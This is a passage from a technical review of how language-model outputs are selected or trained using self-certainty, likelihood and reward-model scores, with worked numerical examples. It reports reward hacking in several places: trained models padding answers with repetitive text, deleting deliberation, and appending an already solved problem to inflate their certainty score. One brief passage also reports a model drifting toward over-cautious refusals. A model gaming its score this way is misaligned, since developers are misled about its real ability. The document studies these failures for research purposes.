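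Kang and colleagues' results for the same Llama model give a rough idea of how much self-certainty usually adds. With 8 samples, choosing by self-certainty beat taking the first usable answer by 5.6 points on MATH and 5.2 on GSM8K. In Kim and Kim's appendix, shuffling lowered Llama's results by 6.0 points on MATH500 and 3.9 on GSM8K. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different temperatures and prompts, but it suggests that shuffling removed most of the gain from self-certainty for this model in mathematics. That would be unlikely if the score ignored the order of the steps.

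Kim and Kim ran the paraphrasing and truncation tests only with Qwen on MATH500, where selection by self-certainty was 97.6 percent accurate. When nearly every sample is correct, selecting by even a useless score works well. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, or one problem in 500, for self-certainty and log-likelihood, and did not lower it for entropy. A good measure of reasoning should pass this test anyway, because the paraphrased sentences make the same argument.

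Kim and Kim truncated the answers, which averaged about 22,000 characters, and found that scoring a fairly short opening portion selected answers about as well as scoring the full text. With log-likelihood and entropy, accuracy fell as they kept more of each answer. This would fit with predictable text near the end inflating the score, but the support is weak because there was so little room for differences.

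Qwen's results on GPQA are better evidence for the fluency explanation. Accuracy had plenty of room to fall, but it went from 61.1 percent to 62.1 percent after shuffling. With 198 questions, however, each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Length could also explain some of the apparent robustness, because shuffling the sentences leaves the number of tokens unchanged, and a score that mostly tracked length would therefore change little even if it didn't measure fluency.

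### Generic replies and subtractive scores

If a score mixes fluency with something more useful, a program could try to measure fluency separately and subtract it. Chatbot researchers did this a decade ago to get rid of generic replies. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) reported that models tended to answer "I don't know" whatever the user had said. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) attributes this to frequency, since conversations repeat a few generic replies many times while each specific reply is rare. The same arithmetic favors junk over varied text, but here the favored reply is a perfectly good sentence.

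Even with length normalization, the replies with the highest average log-likelihood tended to be trivial or generic, according to *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023).

Li and colleagues replaced likelihood with mutual information, which measures how much the prompt and the reply tell about each other. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) gives it as the ratio of their joint probability to the product of their separate probabilities. In logarithms, this becomes a subtraction:

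$$\log \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)$$

The last term is the log-probability of the reply without any prompt. By Bayes' rule, the difference also equals log *p*(*x* | *y*) − log *p*(*x*), and log *p*(*x*) is the same for every reply, so the score ranks replies by how well someone could guess the question from the answer. "I don't know" fits almost any question, so it reveals little about which one was asked. Training a model on this objective is difficult, so Li and colleagues applied it when choosing replies. Their models' replies were more diverse, and human evaluators also preferred them.

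The next table uses invented log-probabilities for three replies to a question about where someone is.

| Reply | With the question | Without it | Difference | Difference, half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know | −4 | −5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| He's in the garden | −9 | −16 | 7 | −1 |
| Garden he in the | −20 | −28 | 8 | −6 |

Ranking by likelihood puts the generic reply first. Ranking by the full difference moves it down but puts the garbled reply first, because text that is very improbable by itself has a very negative log-probability, and subtracting that raises its score a lot. Halving the weight of the subtracted term puts the sensible reply first.

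Kim and Kim's proposed score has the same form. If *R*(*y*) is a confidence score and *R̂*(*y*) is the masked version, they rank answers by

$$R(y) - \alpha \hat{R}(y)$$

with α usually set to 0.5. For a one-sentence answer scored by mean log-probability, with the question hidden and α set to 1, this is exactly the mutual information divided by the length. In a longer answer, it credits sentences that become more probable once the model can see the question and the earlier steps.

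Applying the subtraction to self-certainty lowered average accuracy on all five sets of undisturbed problems, from 65.5 to 64.1 percent on MATH500 and by similar or smaller amounts on the others. Kim and Kim report an average gain of 0.4 points in the text of the paper, but their table contradicts this. They intended the new score to be more sensitive to the order of the steps, but shuffling the steps lowered its accuracy by only 1.0 point on average, compared with 1.3 for plain self-certainty.

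Subtraction also doesn't correct for loops, and the formula suggests it could make the problem worse. Suppose an ordinary sentence has a mean log-probability of −0.4 in context and −1.2 alone. With α at 0.5, it scores 0.2. An exact repeat of a similar sentence might have −0.01 in context, because the model can copy it, and still −1.2 alone, for a score of 0.59. The masked version leaves out the earlier copy, so the subtraction treats the predictability of repeated text as evidence that the steps are connected.

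## Training experiments that maximize certainty

A developer can also train a model with a certainty reward, which is computed from the model's own confidence instead of from correct answers. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely before the next round begins with the updated model. Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's score with the average for answers to the same problem, so only relative scores within a group matter, as in best-of-n.

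### Selection repeated many times

Best-of-n with 64 samples can multiply an output's probability by at most 64. Training has no such limit, because each update builds on the last one. An output with a probability of one in a billion becomes common after about 30 doublings. A KL penalty of strength β usually keeps the model near its starting point, but its effect can be weak. By the earlier formula for preference training, a reward lead of 0.05 ideally multiplies one answer's odds against another by exp(0.05/β), which is about 22,000 when β is 0.005, a value several of these studies use.

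Training a model to maximize a score is a harsher test of the score than using it to select answers, because training can find high-scoring bad answers that are too rare to turn up in a batch of 64. It therefore shows what the score rewards, but not how often best-of-n would choose a bad answer. Training also changes the probabilities used to compute the score, so the score can rise simply because the model has become more confident about everything.

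### The sum shortens answers and the mean repeats

He et al. compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model without instruction tuning. They used about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem and a limit of 7,168 tokens. They tuned the settings for each reward separately.

Rewarding the raw probability of the whole answer made answers very short. Rewarding mean log-probability or negative entropy instead led the model to pad its answers with repetitive text. Both results are expected from the scoring formulas.

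Self-certainty and majority voting, which rewards answers that match the most common result, declined most slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. He and colleagues also tracked best-of-8 accuracy during training, which is how often the highest-scoring of the eight answers was correct. It held up better with these two rewards. But self-certainty may have lasted partly because it changed the model little. When the researchers varied the number of answers per problem, accuracy under self-certainty neither collapsed nor improved much.

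Training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data, even with the most stable settings the researchers found. They attribute this to sharpening, which strengthens whatever the model already prefers. In a separate test, they trained the model on one problem at a time, with mean log-probability as the reward. In 22 of 25 cases, training made the model more confident without changing whether its greedy answer was correct.

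Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, saw similar failures when they compared other rewards with Intuitor, their method of training on self-certainty. Rewarding summed log-probability quickly shortened Qwen2.5-3B's answers. Rewarding mean log-probability lengthened Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers until training became unstable. Rewarding negative entropy made the 1.5B model repeat the same character, whatever the prompt. That model often wrote repetitive text before training, so the reward could reinforce repetition from the first step.

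### Why averaged rewards can also shorten answers

He et al. expected length normalization to reduce the bias towards short answers. But Jin et al. tested four rewards that average over tokens (self-certainty, negative entropy, mean log-probability and probability disparity), and training with each made answers much shorter. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on programming problems, with 16 answers per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens.

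Between steps 10 and 100, the average answer shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, depending on the reward. The repetition ratio rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030. When Jin and colleagues rewarded the same model for passing test cases instead, its answers were still about 5,300 tokens long at step 100, with a repetition ratio of 0.002.

Accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose and then fell. With negative entropy as the reward, it peaked at 16.6 percent at step 30, above the 15.4 percent that training on test cases reached at step 100. Accuracy fell most with self-certainty as the reward, from a peak of 15.2 percent to 9.3 percent by step 200, although self-certainty had been one of the two most durable rewards in He and colleagues' experiment.

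With 16 answers per problem, the runs with the other three rewards ended with answers of 8,000 tokens or more, close to the limit, and entropy near zero. Answers in these runs apparently shrank first and then grew to this length. With 8 or 12 answers per problem, runs with the same rewards ended with short answers.

A mean can produce both failures because it rises when the model deletes uncertain text and when it adds predictable text. Suppose a reasoning model writes 6,500 tokens of deliberation with a mean log-probability of −0.5, followed by an 800-token program with a mean of −0.1. Suppose also that repeated text has a log-probability of −0.01 per token.

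| Answer | Tokens | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberation and program | 7,300 | −0.46 |
| The same, padded to the limit | 8,192 | −0.41 |
| Program only | 800 | −0.10 |
| Program only, padded to the limit | 8,192 | −0.02 |

Deleting the deliberation gains a lot, but padding the full answer gains little because it is already near the limit. Padding becomes worthwhile once the answer is short. A base model that starts with short answers has less deliberation to delete and more room to pad, which fits the repetition He and colleagues saw.

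The response limit alone can't explain the conflicting results, since the two studies used similar limits. Doubling the limit in the example would raise the padded full answer only to −0.21, still below the value for the program by itself. Jin and colleagues also saw short answers when they trained the same model with a limit of 16,000 tokens.

The subject may also affect whether answers get shorter. In coding, a bare program is a complete answer, and its syntax is fairly predictable. Jin and colleagues found the same shortening in a seven-billion-parameter coding model without special reasoning training, which suggests that the subject, rather than long deliberation, explains it. However, *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports sudden drops in length under certainty rewards on mathematics. Neither He and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues trained one model on both coding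 and mathematics, so the explanation remains tentative.

The ranking of the rewards isn't stable either. On Qwen3-4B, self-certainty reached 41.5 percent on LiveCodeBench, compared with 34.6 percent for training on test cases, and it stayed ahead until the end of the 105-step run.

### The appended problem

Training Qwen2.5-3B with Intuitor on 7,500 competition problems raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 54.4 to 61.2 percent, close to the 63.6 percent from training on correct answers. The model's answers also got longer. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests judged by another language model, rose from 3.72 to 7.10 percent, so the gains were not limited to mathematics.

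In these runs, the model in training scored its own answers, so the scorer changed with every update. Zhao and colleagues also tried scoring answers with a frozen copy of the starting model. After about 100 updates with the frozen scorer, the model learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. Answer length jumped and accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable with the updating scorer.

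The trick works because self-certainty is an average over tokens. Suppose a 300-token answer has a self-certainty of 16, and the model adds 60 tokens of an easy solution at 20. The average rises to 16.67, an increase about as large as the 0.68 gap between the correct and incorrect answers to the problem about 16 glasses. Unlike a loop, the extra text can be fluent, correct and free of repeated sentences, so a repetition filter would miss it.

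Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents such exploits. It may help, but it does not remove the incentive to add easy text. Their larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, often solved the given problem and then moved on to an unrelated one even before training, and training with the updating scorer made this more common. They stopped it by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more answers per problem. Their prompt for the 3-billion-parameter model also told it to stop immediately after its final answer.

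In best-of-n, the scorer is frozen too, and so is the model that writes the answers, so an exploit that took about 100 updates to spread is probably rare among ordinary samples. The larger model's habit is more relevant because it existed before training and could appear in any batch. A program can handle it by cutting off each answer after the first final result before scoring it.

When the scorer is updated during training, training can also raise certainty by sharpening the model's distributions. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to maximize self-certainty, instead of using the score to weight sampled answers, accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed.

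### What the early gains consist of

Zhang and colleagues followed training for longer, also with a scorer that updated during training. With self-certainty as the reward, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 52.4 percent to 58.3 percent at step 20, then fell to 45.4 percent by step 80. With mean log-probability as the reward, the same model's training collapsed before the first check at step 20.

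They also counted correct results separately from correct formatting. In the first 20 steps, badly formatted answers dropped from 67 to 3, while correct results, regardless of format, went from 291 to 289. The early gain therefore came from better formatting, not from solving more problems. By step 40, correct results had fallen to 261. (The paper gives this total as 235, but its breakdown adds up to 261.) Discarding unusable outputs had a similar effect in Kang and colleagues' selection experiments.

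An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how shorter answers can help at first. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct value of a product of sines after about 2,900 tokens, but kept looking for another way to check it and ran out of space. After 40 steps of training on negative entropy, it gave the answer directly. By step 80, it worked quickly through a polynomial division problem but added the terms incorrectly and boxed −5*x* + 3 instead of −13*x* + 3. Words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe" became less common during training, as did the model's attempts to check its work.

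The results of self-certainty training depend heavily on the starting model. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct got worse from the first check, and its MATH500 accuracy fell from 63.6 to 49.6 percent after 80 steps. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics improved throughout, from 53.2 to 67.0 percent. Zhang and colleagues argue that models with high initial entropy have more to gain. They blended the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, and found clear gains with up to 15 percent of the tuned weights but little or none with 20 percent. But He and colleagues doubt that entropy is the cause, because the base models in their comparison began with higher entropy and collapsed sooner.

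In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reran Intuitor and got much worse final results than Zhao and colleagues had reported. With both Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on validation problems fell to zero. Zhao and colleagues had improved the same Llama model's accuracy from 43.6 to 47.6 percent. They list only 58 training steps for their smaller models, and they found that a learning rate three times too high made a seven-billion-parameter model deteriorate. Intuitor's success seems to depend heavily on the learning rate and on when training stops.

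Training can also affect how well the score works for selection. Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty separated correct from incorrect answers better after Intuitor training than after training on correct answers. Jin and colleagues found the reverse on programming problems at step 105, when scores had risen for both correct and incorrect answers and overlapped more. Timing may explain the difference, since Jin and colleagues measured a model that had already collapsed. Developers who train on certainty should therefore check whether best-of-n selection by the same score still works.

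### Attempts to prevent collapse

KL penalties have helped only modestly. In He and colleagues' majority-vote training, a penalty delayed collapse by about 40 steps. In Jin and colleagues' runs with mean log-probability, a penalty kept answers from growing to the length limit, but they still ended at about 1,170 tokens. Final accuracy stayed low, at 14.2 percent with the penalty and 13.9 percent without it.

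Small training sets prevented collapse when majority voting supplied the reward. In 600-step runs by He and colleagues on between 32 and 16,384 problems, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The model trained on 32 problems moved only 0.057 nats from its starting point, about half as far as the one trained on 512. Accuracy on other tests improved even when almost all of the initial majority answers to the 32 problems were wrong, so the gain can't have come from learning the right answers to them. When Jin and colleagues trained on 279 programming problems with their four certainty rewards, the small set only postponed the shortening, to about step 70.

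Another option is to stop self-certainty training early and switch to training with correct answers. For Qwen2.5-3B, one pass of Intuitor followed by one pass of ordinary training reached 67.2 percent on MATH500, compared with 64.4 percent for two ordinary passes. Jin and colleagues saw no such benefit on code. Switching after 50 steps gave 15.1 percent, about the same as starting from scratch, and switching after 105 steps gave 12.0 percent.

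Lu and colleagues changed the reward, first by basing it on only some of an answer's tokens. Rewarding self-certainty on the most certain tenth of tokens brought fast gains and then a steep decline, while rewarding it on the least certain tenth preserved more of the improvement. This supports the idea behind DeepConf's lowest window, that certainty is harder to inflate in the least certain parts of an answer.

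The full method, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), sorts each answer's tokens from most to least certain and averages self-certainty in several windows along that ranking. One answer beats another if it scores higher in enough of the windows. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the other eligible answers, and 0 otherwise. The update excludes answers too short to hold the windows. The table gives average accuracy in percent on 12 mathematics and science tests.

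| Model | Before training | Intuitor, best checkpoint | SIF, final checkpoint | Correct answers, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 45.3 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 27.6 |

SIF's final checkpoints beat Intuitor's best ones on all three models, although the gain on Llama is small. SIF also beat training on correct answers for both Qwen models. This is surprising because SIF doesn't use correct answers, but the result may partly reflect how well the comparison runs suited those models.

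The length filter guards against very short answers, but the voting rule does not rule out loops. In the earlier three-answer example, the filter would exclude A, the three-token evasion. With five 20-token windows, C, the 200-token loop, would beat B, the correct answer, in the first four because its repeated tokens fill them, and would lose only in the last. C would therefore win the comparison unless the rule required a win in all five windows.

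## Comparison with the length and style biases of reward models

Reward models also favor certain lengths and styles, and researchers have studied their preferences for longer than those of certainty scores.

### Reward models and length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three kinds of data and measured the correlation between reward and length. It was 0.72 for answers to web questions, 0.55 for answers to technical questions, and 0.67 for synthetic conversations.

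Training a language model with the web-question reward lengthened its average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. Among answers of similar length, only 2 percent of the total gain in reward remained. Another model was trained with a formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. It beat the starting model in 56 percent of simulated comparisons, compared with 58 percent when the real reward model was used.

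Choosing the longest of eight samples did worse, winning 48 percent of comparisons on the web questions, 52 percent on the conversations and 57 percent on the technical questions.

In all three datasets, the preferred answer was slightly more often the longer one. Balancing the web-question data by length removed the positive correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, so it had apparently learned little besides length. Some preference for length is justified, since a longer answer can contain more useful information.

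Current reward models depend on length much less. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each prompt and scored them with five reward models. Four of these are at or near the top of a current leaderboard, and the fifth uses the older DeBERTa architecture. The table gives the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

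| Reward model | General requests | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.024 |

If scores and lengths are roughly normally distributed, the best of 64 scores is about 2.34 standard deviations above average, so with a correlation of ρ, best-of-64 selects an answer about 2.34ρ standard deviations longer than average. For the four newer models on general requests, the selected answer ranges from 0.14 standard deviations shorter than average to 0.31 longer. The same calculation for DeepConf's lowest window, using Mallappa's rank correlation of −0.53 on competition problems, gives an answer 1.24 standard deviations shorter than average. The two studies used different models and tasks, but DeepConf's untrained score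 seems to have a much stronger length bias.

Correlations that mix answers to different prompts look larger. *PIKA* (2025) used a reward model to choose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts and reports a correlation of 0.31. The reward model picked the longest answer 30.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance, and its choices were 7.5 percent longer than the rejected answers.

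Some newer reward models penalize length. Fein and colleagues padded correct solutions to school problems from about 171 words to 477, and several of the newer models then preferred a wrong answer of ordinary length more often. The models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected. The reversal is barely visible in the table, probably because ordinary samples rarely differ almost threefold in length. The direction of the bias also depends on the task. Skywork's Llama model penalized padded mathematics but mildly preferred longer answers to general requests.

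Training against a reward model can still lengthen answers. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on chat prompts lengthened the average answer to general requests from 668 to 729 tokens, while training with a reward model on mathematics shortened it to 400. Adjusting for length and formatting lowered the win rates of models trained on open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points but did not change their ranking.

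### Formatting and tone

Besides length, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes preferences for lists, technical jargon and vague claims. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers biases related to exclamation marks, bold text and the number of paragraphs.

RM-Bench tests reward models in a way that separates style from correctness. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, each answer comes in three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the easy pairs, and the wrong answer has it in the hard pairs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top-ranked reward model scored 89.0 percent on the easy pairs but 46.6 percent on the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a similar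 test built from human votes, using pairs in which people preferred an answer to one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting.

Reward models also give higher scores to answers with a confident tone. When Fein and colleagues opened correct answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the accuracy of the five reward models dropped by an average of 22.6 percent. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this bias to the people who label the data. Earlier studies found that raters mark down answers that express uncertainty and miss more factual errors in assertive ones.

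Agreement with the user has a similar effect. Fein and colleagues took questions that reward models judged correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then preferred the suggested answer 24 to 63 percent of the time.

Certainty scores may also penalize hesitation, since token confidence dips at words such as "Wait". A stock hedge could instead raise the average confidence, since "sure" is highly predictable after "I'm not entirely".

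### What length corrections achieve

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists dividing the reward by the answer's length as one possible correction. This is riskier than dividing a log-probability, because a reward has no natural zero. Suppose a 100-token answer has a reward of 2 and a 200-token answer has a reward of 3. After division, the short answer scores higher (0.020 versus 0.015). Subtracting 10 from both rewards before dividing changes no preference probability, but it makes the long answer score higher (−0.035 versus −0.080).

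Subtracting the effect of length avoids this problem but has others. Post-hoc reward calibration, which Zeyu Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025, fits a curve of reward against length over many answers and subtracts it. In Fein and colleagues' test on general requests, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, and the average correlation among those answers rose from 0.10 to 0.12. With AllenAI's model, best-of-64 accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

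Fein and colleagues' own method finds the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones, and removes it. This reduced the average correlation within prompts to 0.04 and improved length-adjusted win rates for four of the five models. Average accuracy on school mathematics rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, but the whole gain came from the old DeBERTa model, which rose from 32.8 to 36.4 percent. Removing the remaining length bias therefore did little for the accuracy of current reward models.

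Length corrections can also help process reward models, which score each step of a solution. *CoLD* (2025) reports that such a correction improved the selection of mathematics solutions.

Correcting one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a current reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 tokens to 170. It also lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 56 to 41 percent, while the model's stated confidence rose from 80 to 84 percent. The 41 percent figure is an average of four runs, with a wide interval of 29 to 52 percent. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which reward models already score lower.

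Length normalization of log-probabilities has a comparable side effect, because it replaces a preference for short answers with one for predictable padding.

### Over-optimization and the number of samples

Even a useful reward model can give worse results when a program optimizes its score too hard, as Gao and colleagues demonstrated in 2022. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary of that result, true reward declines once training moves a model past a certain KL divergence from its starting point.

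*Majority of the Bests* (2025) offers a simple model of noisy selection. Correct answers have a true reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and the reward model adds exponentially distributed noise with an average size of β. If a share *p* of the samples is correct, best-of-n with a large n picks a correct one with a probability of about

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

The number of samples does not appear in this formula. The largest noise value among *m* answers grows roughly as β ln *m*, so doubling the number of samples raises the best correct score and the best wrong score by the same amount. With *p* = 0.4 and β = 0.5, accuracy levels off at about 83 percent. If the noise is larger for wrong answers than for correct ones, the best wrong score grows faster, and accuracy eventually falls.

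None of this requires a trained score, and selection by perplexity or entropy showed the same pattern in the experiments by Kang and colleagues.

### The two kinds of selector compared

| | Reward models | Scores from the model's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Older models favor long answers; newer ones vary, and some penalize padding | The sum and the lowest window favor short answers; the mean favors predictable text, which is often long |
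| Source of the bias | Human comparisons and the way developers curate them | The arithmetic of the score and the model's writing habits |
| Repetition | Few direct tests | Raises most averages |
| Missing answers | Training can drift towards refusals | Perplexity often favors them; self-certainty scored them low in one test |
| Style | Lists, bold text, assured tone, agreement with the user | Predictable phrasing, long steps |
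| Larger n | Gains can level off or reverse | The same, though self-certainty improved up to 64 samples in one study |
| Repair | Better training data, calibration, edits to activations | Filters for loops and unfinished answers, a different formula, voting |

The entries for reward models on repetition and missing answers are based on little evidence. A reward model scores the whole text, so it could learn to penalize a loop, but it can also fail to penalize obvious defects. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit in which a leading reward model favored fabricated quotations and triple spaces between words. They also cite an experiment in which a language model trained with a length-penalized reward drifted towards over-cautious refusals.

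### Can a program hack a score that nobody trained?

Kang and colleagues list reward hacking, in which a model exploits weaknesses in its reward, as one drawback of reward models. Self-certainty may still have this problem, even though it requires no training.

Best-of-n selection doesn't train the language model, whether the score comes from a reward model or from likelihood or self-certainty. In both cases a program picks the highest-scoring of n samples, and the earlier bound on KL divergence applies to any score. The main concern is whether bad answers can easily score well. Self-certainty can rise when an answer loops or when the model appends an easy problem, even though nobody trained the formula to reward either.

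The argument is partly right, since an untrained score can pick up annotators' tastes only indirectly, when developers tune the language model on human preferences. One tuning method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model directly on pairs of answers, so that its log-probabilities, relative to the starting model's, act as a reward. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rafailov and colleagues in which a DPO-trained summarization model's outputs grew rapidly longer once the beam search used a beam wider than five. In translation, wider beams made outputs shorter. Preference training may therefore reverse the length bias of likelihood as well as weaken it.

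Developers also have fewer ways to fix an untrained score. They can collect new comparisons to retrain a reward model that scores lists too highly, but self-certainty has no training data to correct.

### Evidence from the same answers

To find out whether reward models make the same mistakes as selection by likelihood or self-certainty, researchers would have to apply both methods to the same answers and compare the choices. Several studies have done something similar.

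Ong and colleagues found that PiCSAR was almost as accurate as two reward models on mathematics problems, but the methods may still have chosen different answers. If two selectors each get 65 of 100 problems right, the number they both get right could be anywhere from 30 to 65.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) scored the same responses to open-ended questions with perplexity, reward models and language-model judges, and correlated each score with human ratings. These correlations show how well each scorer matches people, but not how well the scorers match each other. If perplexity and a reward model each had a correlation of 0.4 with human ratings, their correlation with each other could be anywhere from −0.68 to 1.

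Fein and colleagues compared rewards with likelihood more directly. They took 4,800 answers written by 24 language models and computed each answer's log-probability per byte under ten models. From each model's value they subtracted the median of the other nine, to isolate how much the answer resembles that model's style. Most correlations with reward were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value. But all five reward models tended to give higher rewards to text that was relatively probable under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

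Selecting by that model's likelihood might therefore reproduce some of the reward models' preferences. But the subtraction also removes whatever is likely under all the language models, including generic phrasing, and the bias toward generic phrasing is the one that matters most here. Tan and colleagues' correlation between log-probability and reward doesn't use this subtraction, but it pools answers to different prompts.

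Language-model judges may also favor probable text. *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025) found that models checking mathematics solutions were more likely to call a solution wrong when it had high perplexity under the checking model. A judge may therefore add less independent evidence to a likelihood score than it seems to. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) found that a confidence score separated correct from incorrect solutions better than perplexity or a judge did, but it compared only methods that need no trained reward model.

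None of these studies reports whether reward models and certainty scores choose bad answers to the same prompts. In a direct test, several language models would write 64 answers per prompt. The prompts would include mathematics problems with known results and open-ended requests whose answers people could rate. Reward models, certainty scores and simple rules, such as taking the shortest answer, would then choose from the same pools of answers.

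The analysis would have to allow for how difficult each prompt is. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and each selector errs on 10 percent of the easy ones and 70 percent of the hard ones. Even if the errors of two selectors are independent on each prompt, both will err together 25 percent of the time, compared with the 16 percent expected from their overall error rates of 40 percent. Researchers would therefore need several pools of answers for each prompt. They could also add a loop, a list or a hedge to an answer without changing its content, and see which selectors change their choice.

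### When a biased selector still helps

Combining a biased score with another score can improve selection if their errors differ. Suppose two scores each have a correlation of 0.4 with quality, and a program puts them on the same scale and averages them. If their errors are unrelated, the average has a correlation of about 0.53 with quality. If the scores have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the average has a correlation of only 0.42 with quality.

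The summed log-probability favors short answers, so it would partly offset an older reward model's preference for long ones. Combined with a newer reward model that penalizes padding, it could strengthen the preference for short answers.

Voting is the better-tested combination, and in the earlier selection experiments self-certainty was more accurate when it weighted votes than when it picked a single answer. But a vote can only choose a correct answer if one was sampled. In Mallappa's data, at least one of the 16 answers was correct for 92.5 percent of competition problems, and majority voting already got 92.0 percent right. For school problems the figures were 98.0 and 91.0 percent, which left more room for improvement. Filtering the answers to school problems by various scores before the vote gave between 87.7 and 93.3 percent, and no score improved results consistently.

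*Majority of the Bests* combines selection and voting differently. It repeatedly draws smaller batches from the pool, runs best-of-n on each, and returns the final answer that wins most often. It behaves much like majority voting when the reward model is uninformative, and like best-of-n when the reward model is perfect. Self-certainty could replace the reward, since the procedure needs only a score for each answer.

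This method still needs final answers that match, so it doesn't work for essays or advice. One of the few combinations left for those is to average a certainty score with a reward model's score. Whether that helps depends on how much the two scores' errors overlap on open-ended prompts, which existing studies have not measured.
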